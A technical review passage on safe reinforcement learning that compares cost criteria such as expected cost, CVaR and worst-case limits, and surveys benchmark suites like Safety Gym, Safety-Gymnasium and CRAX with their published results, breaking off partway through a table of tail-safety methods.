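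The same argument is weaker for averages. According to the survey, a limit on expected total cost is a special case of limits on expected cost at each step, where each step's limit is the expected remaining budget. But that limit depends on the policy, so designers can't set it in advance. Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1. An agent stays within budget if it incurs a cost of 1 on either step and none on the other. Fixed step limits that allow both possibilities must be at least 1 on each step, so they also allow a total cost of 2.

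Stricter criteria usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, sometimes by a lot. The robot's only route to the goal earns 10 and takes 50 hazard steps. With a budget of 25 on the mean, it can cross in half of its episodes, for an average return of 5. With the same budget on CVaR at 0.1, it can cross in only one episode in twenty, for an average return of 0.5. If the total must stay within 25 with probability one, it can never cross.

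### The worst possible outcome

The oldest of these ideas in reinforcement learning is also the strictest. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value can be a treacherous guide and proposed the *minimax criterion*, which judges a policy by the worst outcome that could happen, however unlikely. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

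$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w \in \Omega^\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}[R],$$

where $R$ is the return and $\Omega^\pi$ is the set of all trajectories that can occur under the policy $\pi$.

They reproduce an example of Heger's in which the minimax criterion looks sensible. One policy gets 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while the other always gets 310, not counting a later reward that both receive. Maximising the expected return means risking a loss of 266 to gain 1 on average. The minimax criterion selects the policy that always gets 310, as most people probably would.

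Suppose the agent walks along a cliff, and each step at the edge has a 1% chance of slipping off. A careful route to the goal has two steps at the edge, and a careless one has 20. The chance of a fall is $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%, on the careful route and $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, on the careless one. The worst outcome on both routes is a fall, so if all falls are equally bad, both get the same minimax score. Reducing the chance of a slip to one in a million would not improve either score. If every route to the goal includes a step at the edge, the best policy under this criterion is not to set out.

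Noise and randomized policies can cause the same problem as slippery ground. Many simulators add noise from a bell-shaped distribution, which has no largest value, so an arbitrarily hard push is always possible. Policies in current work also usually give every action some probability, so the agent might step off the cliff without slipping. Criteria that require safety with probability one have the same weakness, because no policy satisfies them if every policy has some chance of failing.

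Heger's learning algorithm, $\hat{Q}$-learning, shows what this means in training. After each step it updates its estimate of an action's value by

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t),\; r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a)\right\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The estimate can fall but never rise, so a single slip in a million steps lowers it permanently. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the algorithm in a cliff world with random slips in 2003 and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett's alternative mixes the values of the best and worst next actions, with a weight $\beta$ on the worst. At $\beta = 0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as before, but it did reach the goal in some cases.

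*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) describes the worst-case criterion as typically too restrictive. That seems right for any benchmark with unbounded noise. The criterion still makes sense when some policy can rule out catastrophe, or when no reward for reaching the goal would justify any chance of catastrophe.

Heger also proposed a milder version, which ignores outcomes with a probability below some level $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it ignores the 2% chance of a fall on the careful route but still counts the 18% chance on the careless route. This distinguishes the two policies, but it does not account for how bad the ignored outcomes are. With $\alpha$ at 15%, the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred has a cost of zero, whether each bad episode costs 100 or 1,000.

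### The worst tenth of episodes

CVaR keeps the severity of the rare episodes in the score. If $F_C^{-1}(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of episodes do not exceed, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_C^{-1}(1-u)\,du,$$

the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred it is 100 at any level up to 0.1. Above that level the good episodes dilute the bad ones, so that CVaR is 50 at 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 10 at 1, where it equals the mean. With a budget of 25, this policy fails at any level below 0.4.

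Papers often use a shorter formula, $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)]$. It gives the same answer when costs vary continuously, but it can be far off when many episodes share the same cost. In the example, 90% of episodes have zero cost, so $F_C^{-1}(0.9)$ is 0. Every episode has a cost of at least 0, so the formula averages all of them and returns 10. Because zero-cost episodes are common in safety benchmarks, sorting the episodes by cost and averaging the worst tenth by count is safer.

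CVaR is still an average. If a policy has a cost of 100 in two episodes out of a hundred and zero in the rest, its CVaR at 0.1 is 20, so it passes any limit of 20 or more.

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) made CVaR the training constraint. Each episode in their motivating example has two steps. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay still, for no reward and no cost. The limit on expected total cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step meets this limit, with an expected cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes its actual cost is 2, which is above 1.95.

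Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, extends an algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network together. An actor chooses the actions, and critics predict what will follow from them. An ordinary safety critic predicts only the mean of the cost still to come. In WCSAC it predicts the mean $Q_c$ and the variance $V_c$, treats the cost as normally distributed, and estimates CVaR as

$$\Gamma = Q_c + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c},$$

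where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor in front of the square root is about 1.75. The algorithm then adjusts the penalty weight by comparing $\Gamma$, instead of the mean, with the budget, so a bad tail can raise the penalty even when the mean is within budget.

The normal approximation is convenient but can underestimate rare, high costs. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 35 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others. Its mean cost is 3.5 and its standard deviation 10.5, so the formula gives a CVaR at 0.1 of about 21.9, within a budget of 25, but the true value is 35. In a later version, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the normal distribution with *quantile regression*, which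 learns the shape of the cost distribution directly. They found that this led to more conservative behaviour, and to better performance where costs were not normally distributed.

The WCSAC paper's definition of safety is stricter than a limit on the CVaR of whole episodes, because the limit applies to the cost still to come from every step the agent visits. The policy with only two bad episodes in a hundred has a CVaR of 20 measured from the start, but just before it enters the hazard zone in a bad episode, the cost still to come may be 100. However, the training procedure doesn't enforce the limit at each step. It adjusts a single penalty weight using the average gap between $\Gamma$ and the budget over many stored states. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) describes a similar mismatch in the method that WCSAC extends, which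 was described as constraining safety at every time step but implemented with a constraint only on the average over time. Readers may therefore need to check an algorithm's update rule as well as its definition of safety to know which criterion it enforces.

### The worst moment of an episode

A robot holding a glass should let go only when the glass is over a stable surface, because a single mistake is enough to break it. For requirements like this, *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the largest cost at any step of an episode. A separate constraint for every step would be impractical, because the computation would grow nearly as the cube of the episode's length.

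They avoid this with what they call a *Maximum Markov decision process*. The state includes an extra number, $M_t$, which records the largest step cost so far. At each step the environment emits only the increase in that record,

$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\, 0\},$$

with $D_0 = c_0$ at the start. If a robot presses on an obstacle with forces of 0, 3, 2, 5 and 1 newtons on successive steps, the increases are 0, 3, 0, 2 and 0. They add up to 5, the largest force. The maximum has become a sum, and algorithms that control expected sums can now control it. The constraint is

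$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} D_t\right] \le w,$$

where $w$ is the limit and $H$ the last step.

Reachability analysis also uses the largest violation along a trajectory, but computes it with a maximum at each step instead of a sum. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the sum is easier to use in learning because existing theory bounds how much an expected sum can change when the policy changes. The 2023 algorithm uses such a bound to keep each update within the limit. It adds a safety margin of $2(H+1)\,\epsilon\sqrt{\delta/2}$ to the predicted maximum, where $\delta$ limits the size of the update and $\epsilon$ measures its largest effect on the expected increases in any state. In an episode of 1,000 steps with $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is about $141\,\epsilon$. A margin this large would often leave little room to learn,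 and the algorithm that the researchers ran only approximates the update that the theory justifies.

Even if the guarantee held exactly, it would cover the largest violation in each episode, averaged over many episodes. When every unsafe step costs 1, the largest step cost is 1 in an episode with any unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so this average is the probability that an episode includes an unsafe step. For the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred, that is 0.1. When costs depend on severity, the average can be low even if some events are severe. A robot that hits something at 10 m/s in one episode out of ten, and touches nothing in the others, has an expected maximum impact speed of 1 m/s. It would satisfy a limit of 2 m/s on that average, even though all its collisions are faster than 2 m/s.

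The 2024 paper tries to correct this by adding the variance. If $E$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the largest step cost, the new constraint is

$$E + kV \le w,$$

where the designer chooses $k$. The colliding robot has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so with $k = 1$ the left side is 10 and the robot fails. Zhao and colleagues prove that the largest step cost stays at or below $E + kV$ with a probability of at least

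$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance of any policy.

This improves on limiting the mean alone, and it requires no knowledge of the physics. But the guarantee is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution of costs. If $\psi$ were also 9, $k = 1$ would give 90% confidence. For 99% confidence, $k$ would need to be about 3.3, and the bound for this robot would be about 31 m/s, three times the speed of its hardest collision. The guarantee also requires $\psi$ to be above zero. If the robot can avoid all contact by standing still, that policy has no variance, and the formula gives a confidence of zero for any $k$. In such a task, the method is better understood as a penalty on variable outcomes than as a guarantee.

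### Unknown physics and hostile opponents

So far the chances of a slip or a collision have been fixed numbers. In practice, designers estimate them from limited or noisy data, and they may change while the agent is running. A different kind of worst case covers this uncertainty. The designer specifies an *uncertainty set* $P$ of possible environment dynamics and judges the policy by its expected result under the worst of them. For a cost budget the requirement is

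$$\max_{p \in P} J_C(\pi, p) \le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi,p)$ is the expected episode cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$.

García and Fernández classify both this and Heger's criterion as worst-case criteria, but they behave differently. Suppose the chance of a slip at the cliff's edge is between 1% and 5%. At the worst value, 5%, the agent falls in about 10% of episodes with the careful policy and about 64% with the careless one. The careful policy now gets a better score, because the worst case covers only the unknown probability of slipping and leaves the slips to chance.

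The result depends heavily on the size of the set. Suppose a jammed wheel causes the policy's ten bad episodes in a hundred, and each jam incurs a cost of 100. If the set allows a jam probability of up to 20%, the worst expected cost is 20, which is within the budget of 25. If it allows up to 30%, the worst expected cost is 30, and the policy fails. This kind of test also gives little information about the tail, since even the accepted policy may incur a cost of 100 in one episode out of five.

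An adversary is a stronger test than unknown but fixed physics. Suppose a side wind of up to 5 newtons acts on a walking robot. If the wind is constant, the robot can work out its direction within a few steps and lean into it. An adversary that controls the wind can wait until the robot leans and then reverse it. It can also keep the wind constant if that does more damage, so the worst result against the adversary is always at least as bad as the worst result in a constant wind of up to the same strength. If the adversary could choose every random outcome, including each slip, the test would become Heger's minimax criterion again, and the careful and careless routes would get the same score. A useful adversarial test therefore needs a justified limit on what the adversary can do.

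CVaR is also a worst case against a limited adversary. Suppose an adversary can change how often episodes occur, but can't multiply the probability of any episode by more than ten. For the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred, the adversary would make every episode bad, and the mean cost would be 100, which is the CVaR at 0.1. An adversary limited to a factor of 2.5 could raise the share of bad episodes only to a quarter, so the mean cost would be 25, which is the CVaR at 0.4. García and Fernández cite a similar equivalence between worst-case criteria and criteria that apply an exponential function to the return.

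This adversary can only make existing failures more common, while a change in the environment's physics can produce failures that never occurred before. A robot that never skids on a simulator's dry floor may have a CVaR of zero at every level and still slide into the hazard zone in every episode on a wet floor.

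## The standard benchmark suites and their results

Researchers usually test safe-learning methods on shared benchmark suites, several of which copy or extend OpenAI's Safety Gym. Safety Gym's robots, cost functions and scoring rules still shape what a "safe" result means.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues combined three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 ready-made environments, which run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors and has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can do the tasks.

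In the Goal task the robot drives to a marked area, which jumps to a new place each time the robot arrives. In Button it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it pushes a box into the marked area.

Level 0 contains nothing dangerous and only tests whether an algorithm can learn the task. Levels 1 and 2 introduce as many as five kinds of danger. *Hazards* are the painted circles from the earlier example. *Vases* are light blocks that the agent must not touch or move, *pillars* are fixed obstacles, and *gremlins* are moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe.

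| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards, and one vase that costs nothing to hit | More hazards, and vases that do cost |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards, and one pillar that costs nothing to hit | More hazards, and pillars that do cost |

A robot can therefore smash the vase in the level 1 Goal task and still get a perfect safety score.

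The software can report a separate cost for each kind of danger, but the benchmark merges them into one number, which is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. A step on which the agent drives through a hazard and knocks over a vase therefore has the same cost as a step on which it grazes the hazard's edge. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25.

The robots also have an easier job than real ones would. They sense their surroundings with a simulated lidar, a ring of distance sensors. Each sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the agent never has to tell a vase from a goal. Layouts change at random in every episode, but Ray and colleagues did not set aside any layouts for testing. A good score shows that a policy copes with new arrangements of familiar objects.

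### How Safety Gym scores an algorithm

For each training run, Ray and colleagues recorded the final policy's mean return $J_R$, its mean episode cost $J_C$, and the cost per step over all of training. These numbers differ a lot between environments, so they divided them by the results of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that pays no attention to cost. The normalised violation is

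$$M = \frac{\max(0,\, J_C - d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d},$$

where $d$ is the budget. If PPO has a mean cost of 125 in some environment and another method has 35, that method's violation is 10/100, or 0.1. They then averaged over environments and training runs.

Because the formula takes a maximum, a run that finishes 10 below budget scores zero and can't offset another run that finishes 10 above. Within a single run, though, low-cost episodes still offset high-cost ones, because $J_C$ is a mean over episodes.

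Ray and colleagues tested PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each, which adds an adjustable penalty weight on cost. The fifth algorithm was CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with dangers.

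| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost budget but lost most of the return. CPO kept over three quarters of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost, so it ranks below the Lagrangian methods under the rule that any policy within budget beats any policy over it. This surprised the three researchers, one of whom, Achiam, had helped to invent CPO. In its original tests in 2017, CPO had done better than the Lagrangian approach. The researchers attributed the reversal to approximation errors in CPO's updates and to harder environments.

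The averages combine very different results. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's return on level 1 and 15% on level 2. With Doggo, it earned 5% and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk and score well. These agents were "safe" mainly in the sense that they achieved little. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the results might not reflect the best performance of any of them.

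### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, an interface to the MuJoCo simulator that its developers stopped updating after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly and made it installable with one command. It also added several tasks and two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant". In the new velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running and incurs cost by running too fast. In other new tasks, the agent sees only camera images, several agents each control part of one body, or a pair of hands throws and catches a ball while keeping the joints of one finger within a narrow range.

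They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and published results for 54 environments. The suite probably owes much of its success to its working baselines and easy installation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark for safe learning with continuous control. Researchers still test new methods on it. *CSPO* (2026), for instance, compares a new algorithm with the usual baselines on nine of its tasks.

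The published results differ considerably between velocity and navigation tasks. On the six single-agent velocity tasks, PPO typically has a cost in the hundreds per episode, and a robot can avoid nearly all of it by running more slowly. Compared with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward on these tasks. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe methods stayed within the budget, but their detailed results show four exceptions among the 48 combinations of method and task. The largest was TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, with a mean cost of 59.9.

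Navigation is harder because the layout changes every time. With the cost budget set at 25, PPO-Lagrangian met it on 25 of the 40 navigation tasks and CPO met it on 15. In some of these cases, the agent achieved almost nothing. On the level 2 Goal task with Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of zero but a return of only 0.06, while PPO had a return of 42. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a similar effect on a driving route that its agents could not complete, where cost largely followed the distance travelled, so an agent that hardly moved would look safe.

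Ji and colleagues also compared their code with earlier implementations of the same algorithms. On the level 1 Goal task with Point, PPO-Lagrangian ended 50% over budget in SafePO and 23% under budget in OpenAI's original code. On the humanoid, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.38 times the budget in SafePO, 0.79 times in a second library and 0.01 times in OpenAI's code, where it had learned very little. Whether an algorithm is reported to pass a task therefore depends on the implementation and settings used.

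### Other suites

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) presented an alternative based on PyBullet, a free physics engine. Gronauer's original motive was that most suites depended on proprietary software such as MuJoCo, although MuJoCo had become free to use by the time the paper appeared in January 2022. The table compares Bullet-Safety-Gym with four other suites. HASARD and SafeOR-Gym both date from 2025.

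| Suite | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Sixteen tasks on a free simulator, including a drone. It ignores costs during training and tests the final policy with its exploration noise switched off. |
| safe-control-gym | Control tasks in which the tester can disturb a robot's inputs, state or mass properties, a kind of test that Robust Gymnasium later made its main subject. |
| GUARD | A wide choice of robots, tasks and safety constraints, with its own implementations of safe-learning algorithms. |
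| HASARD | Safe learning from images, in 3D scenes built on the engine of a first-person shooter game. |
| SafeOR-Gym | Constrained planning problems from operations research in place of robots. |

In Gronauer's tests, TRPO-Lagrangian beat three other constrained methods on 10 of the 16 tasks. It did worse when the robot had to gather apples and avoid bombs, where reward and cost are both rare. One of the other methods, PCPO, first takes a step towards higher reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest one it predicts will stay within the cost limit.

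Gronauer searched over a grid of settings for each algorithm on each task and reported the best result that met the budget. No single setting kept costs within budget on all tasks. The scores therefore show how well each algorithm performs after tuning on the test task itself, which is much better than a user could expect on a new problem.

### CRAX

Training on Safety-Gymnasium is slow because its physics simulation runs on CPUs. CRAX, released in June 2026, runs the simulation on the same GPU that trains the network. On three comparable tasks, it reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues ran their whole evaluation in two weeks on one GPU, and estimate that it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

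They used this speed for a much larger comparison than earlier suites had allowed. It covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Task and robot | What causes cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point | Entering or hitting hazards | 12 hazards become 20, of which 8 are solid |
| Circle, Point | Leaving the arena, or entering hazards | The arena shrinks, and 2 hazards appear |
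| Push, Point | Entering or hitting hazards | The target area starts to move |
| Reach, two-part arm | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4 hazards become 10 |
| Pathway, two-legged walker | Stepping in hazards, or falling | The largest gap between hazards falls from 6 m to 2 m |
| Height, humanoid | Rising above a low "ceiling" | The limit falls from 1.30 m to 1.00 m |
| Lift, six-legged spider | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | 2 restricted feet become 4 |
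| Velocity, humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit falls from 1.41 m/s to 0.71 m/s |

The budget is 25 for every task, although episodes last 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push. If every unsafe step cost 1, the budget would allow contact on 12.5% of steps in Reach and 1.25% in Push.

Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven safe methods for 500 million steps, with ten training runs for each combination of method, task and level. They evaluated the final policies over 128 episodes. The next table counts each method's wins across the 24 combinations of task and level. A method wins if it has the highest return among the methods whose mean cost was below 25.

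| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from the reward with a fixed weight of 1 | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty weight during training | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the weight with the controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent how much of its budget remains | 1 | 25% |
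| P3O | Raises a penalty step by step while the policy is over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Solves for the best policy close to the current one that meets the budget, then fits the network to it | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when cost is within budget and reduces cost when it is not | 3 | 58% |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost budget only once, on the easiest Circle task, where its mean cost was 25.3. This reliability usually came with a low return. P3O and FOCOPS ranked first far more often but also exceeded the budget more often.

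Plain PPO won on the easiest Height task and the middle Pathway task because the constraint had no effect there. Even an agent trained without the cost signal stays below the cost limit of 25 on both. These tasks measure how well the methods learn to walk and give little information about safety.

### Why no method comes first everywhere

The methods are good at different things. FOCOPS won Push at all three levels, but it barely learned to move forward on legs. It earned a reward of 228 on the easiest Velocity task, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443, and 877 on the easiest Pathway task, where P3O earned 9,137. The experiments don't establish why. One method may well lead throughout on a narrower range of problems. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) reports that FOCOPS was the best safe-learning method in three simulated assembly jobs,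 at both force limits tested.

Settings affect results as much as the choice of method does. PPO has a "clip" parameter that limits how strongly each batch of experience changes the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O on the easiest Push task rose from between 25 and 34 to just over 81. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this parameter, scored about 50 in the same tests. FOCOPS's win on that task therefore depended on the other methods' default settings, which came from earlier work on walking tasks without safety constraints. Costs changed much less than returns, so the finding that PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stay close to the cost budget is more reliable than the ranking by return.

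The results also depend considerably on the scoring rule. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its mean cost of 25.1 was just over the budget of 25, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Allowing a 10% overshoot, so that a policy passes with a mean cost of up to 27.5, raises CRPO from 3 wins to 5 and from 58% within budget to 88%. FOCOPS goes from 83% to 96% within budget, while P3O drops from 8 wins to 7. This tolerance would be no use to a designer with a hard legal limit, but the budget of 25 is not a limit of that kind.

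Counting wins also ignores the margin of each win. On the hardest Lift task, P3O won with a return of 0.1, while the other methods that met the budget scored 0.0 and unconstrained PPO scored 15.6. None of these safe policies could do the task, yet this win counts as much towards P3O's total as any other.

Another possible rule is to subtract a weighted cost from the return. The table shows the results for three methods on the easiest Circle task.

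| Method | Return | Cost | Score at price 0.5 | Score at price 0.7 | Score at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 127.0 | 45.0 | **104.5** | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| CRPO | 114.5 | 24.7 | 102.2 | **97.2** | 89.8 |
| PPO-Cost | 103.8 | 11.9 | 97.9 | 95.5 | **91.9** |

Each method ranks first at one of the cost weights. PPO-Cost ranks first at a weight of 1, the weight it was trained with. CRPO ranks first under CRAX's own rule, which gives PPO-Cost no credit for having less than half of CRPO's cost. This rule makes sense if reducing cost further below the budget has no value, as Ray and colleagues argued when they introduced budgets, but it is hard to defend if each unsafe step may injure someone.

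The ranking changes again if harm during training counts. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the methods exceeded the budget on the level 1 tasks over all of training. P3O, which had the most wins, also had the largest excess on every task except Circle. On Velocity, its average excess was larger than the budget itself, although its final policy passed.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

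Because training runs vary, any ranking of methods is partly luck. To find out how much, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each level 1 task. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the final score from the first two runs, the first three, and so on. The interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further runs narrowed it only slightly.

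The main results use ten runs, which gave a margin of error of about 5% on Goal and Circle and 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. Even on Goal, one of the steadiest tasks, ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish the level 1 returns of PPO-Lagrangian (34.3), PPO-PID (34.0) and CRPO (33.2).

Most published comparisons use fewer runs. Ray and colleagues used three per environment, and Gronauer used four. With so few runs, a result can look more precise than it is. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree.

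On Reach, PPO-Sauté won the easiest level with an average return of 176.6 over ten runs. In the tests that compared different settings, three runs listed as using the same settings as those ten averaged 24.8. Chance or an unrecorded difference between the experiments could explain the gap, and in either case PPO-Sauté's only win deserves little weight.

### Learning from images

In all these results, the agent receives exact measurements of its own body, and the navigating robots also have lidar. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the level 1 tests with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS using only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful. Even plain PPO, which has no safety constraint, failed on these tasks, so the obstacle was learning to act from images rather than safety.

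The other three tasks, Goal, Push and Circle, do test safety. Every method got a lower return with a camera on the robot than with exact measurements, and a lower return still with a camera that watched the scene from outside. The constrained methods also stayed within the budget less reliably when they used cameras, and none of them learned to push the box with the outside camera. Real robots often rely on cameras, so scores from exact measurements probably overstate how well these methods would work on them.

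### Work since CRAX

Very fast simulation can leave a safe reinforcement learning algorithm without a fresh episode cost to compare with its budget. Lim and Yoo examined this problem in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (November 2026). They rebuilt Safety Gym's Goal task for Point and Car on the same accelerated engine that CRAX uses. Thousands of copies of the environment run in parallel, and the policy changes every ten steps. Episodes are far longer than that, so most updates happen when no copy has just finished one. When CPO reused the last known cost, its final mean costs were 55.5 for Point and 65.9 for Car, against a budget of 25.

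Lim and Yoo start the copies at staggered times, so that at any moment some are near the beginning of an episode, some in the middle and some near the end. Adding up the average cost of each stretch gives an estimate $\hat J_C$ for a whole episode. The algorithm then requires

$$\hat J_C + \beta + \varepsilon \le d,$$

where $\beta$ allows for sampling error and $\varepsilon$ for the influence of earlier policies on where each stretch begins. With 8,000 copies and no margin, CPO finished slightly over budget, at 27.0 and 26.5. With the margin it finished at 21.2 and 21.1 and lost about a tenth of its return. With 2,000 copies the sampling error is larger, and on Point the margin cost nearly half of the return. CPO's habit of overshooting, visible since 2019, thus seems fairly easy to correct when data are plentiful. Most of the benefit came from $\beta$.

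Other recent work tests agents differently in the same environments. *CORMA* (2026) gives agents two or three constraints at once on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, such as avoiding collisions while driving neither too fast nor too slowly. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tests agents that learn only from recorded data. It follows a protocol with budgets of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym, three training runs, and 20 test episodes per run.

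Under that protocol, too, a policy counts as safe if its average episode cost is within the budget. Tomilin and colleagues list as a limitation of CRAX that they evaluated safety only through expected cumulative cost. Their 128 evaluation episodes could have shown how bad the worst ones were, but they published only the means.

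## What average cost hides about the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium with five common algorithms and ran each policy for 100 episodes. They recorded the average cost of all 100 episodes and also that of the ten worst, which the standard suites leave out. They call a policy *tail-safe* if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes, its CVaR at 0.1, is within the budget of 25. In their first experiment, on three navigation tasks, none of the algorithms met this standard.

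### Five algorithms on three tasks

The tasks were PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 (levels 1 and 2 of the Goal task with the Point robot) and PointButton1 (level 1 of the Button task). Four of the five algorithms also appear in the earlier benchmark comparisons. The fifth, SAC-Lagrangian, adds an adjustable penalty weight to soft actor-critic, which WCSAC also extends. Every episode had a new layout, and each policy took its mean action in every state instead of sampling one.

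The table gives averages over the available training runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it and shows the average cost of the other 90 episodes.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
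| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The average is most misleading for CPO on PointGoal1. Its mean cost of 19 would pass in any of the usual comparisons, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and produced nearly three quarters of its total cost.

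The policies in the other eight rows fail differently, because their mean cost is already over budget. In the first three, even the better 90 episodes had a cost of about 40 each. A benchmark that reported only means would still have failed these policies, but understated how bad they were.

A second experiment produced two more cases like CPO's, both on PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. OQ-SAC, a controller that Tetteh and Fleming built for the study, had a mean of 20 and averaged 204 in its worst tenth. CVaR at 0.1 cannot be more than ten times the mean, so nearly all of OQ-SAC's cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. The pattern is the same as in the earlier example of a policy with ten bad episodes, but the bad episodes here had twice the cost. Neither policy earned any return, so neither was useful even in its harmless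 episodes.

### Four ways to tighten the constraint

Constraining the average cost does not necessarily limit the cost of the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming therefore tried four stricter approaches in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

| Approach | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | A network predicts the worst violation still to come. The agent seeks reward where it predicts safety and only reduces the violation elsewhere. | 13 |
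| Budget as state | As in PPO-Sauté, the agent observes its remaining budget. Once it has overspent, a penalty replaces the reward. | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | The penalty weight responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean. | 12 |
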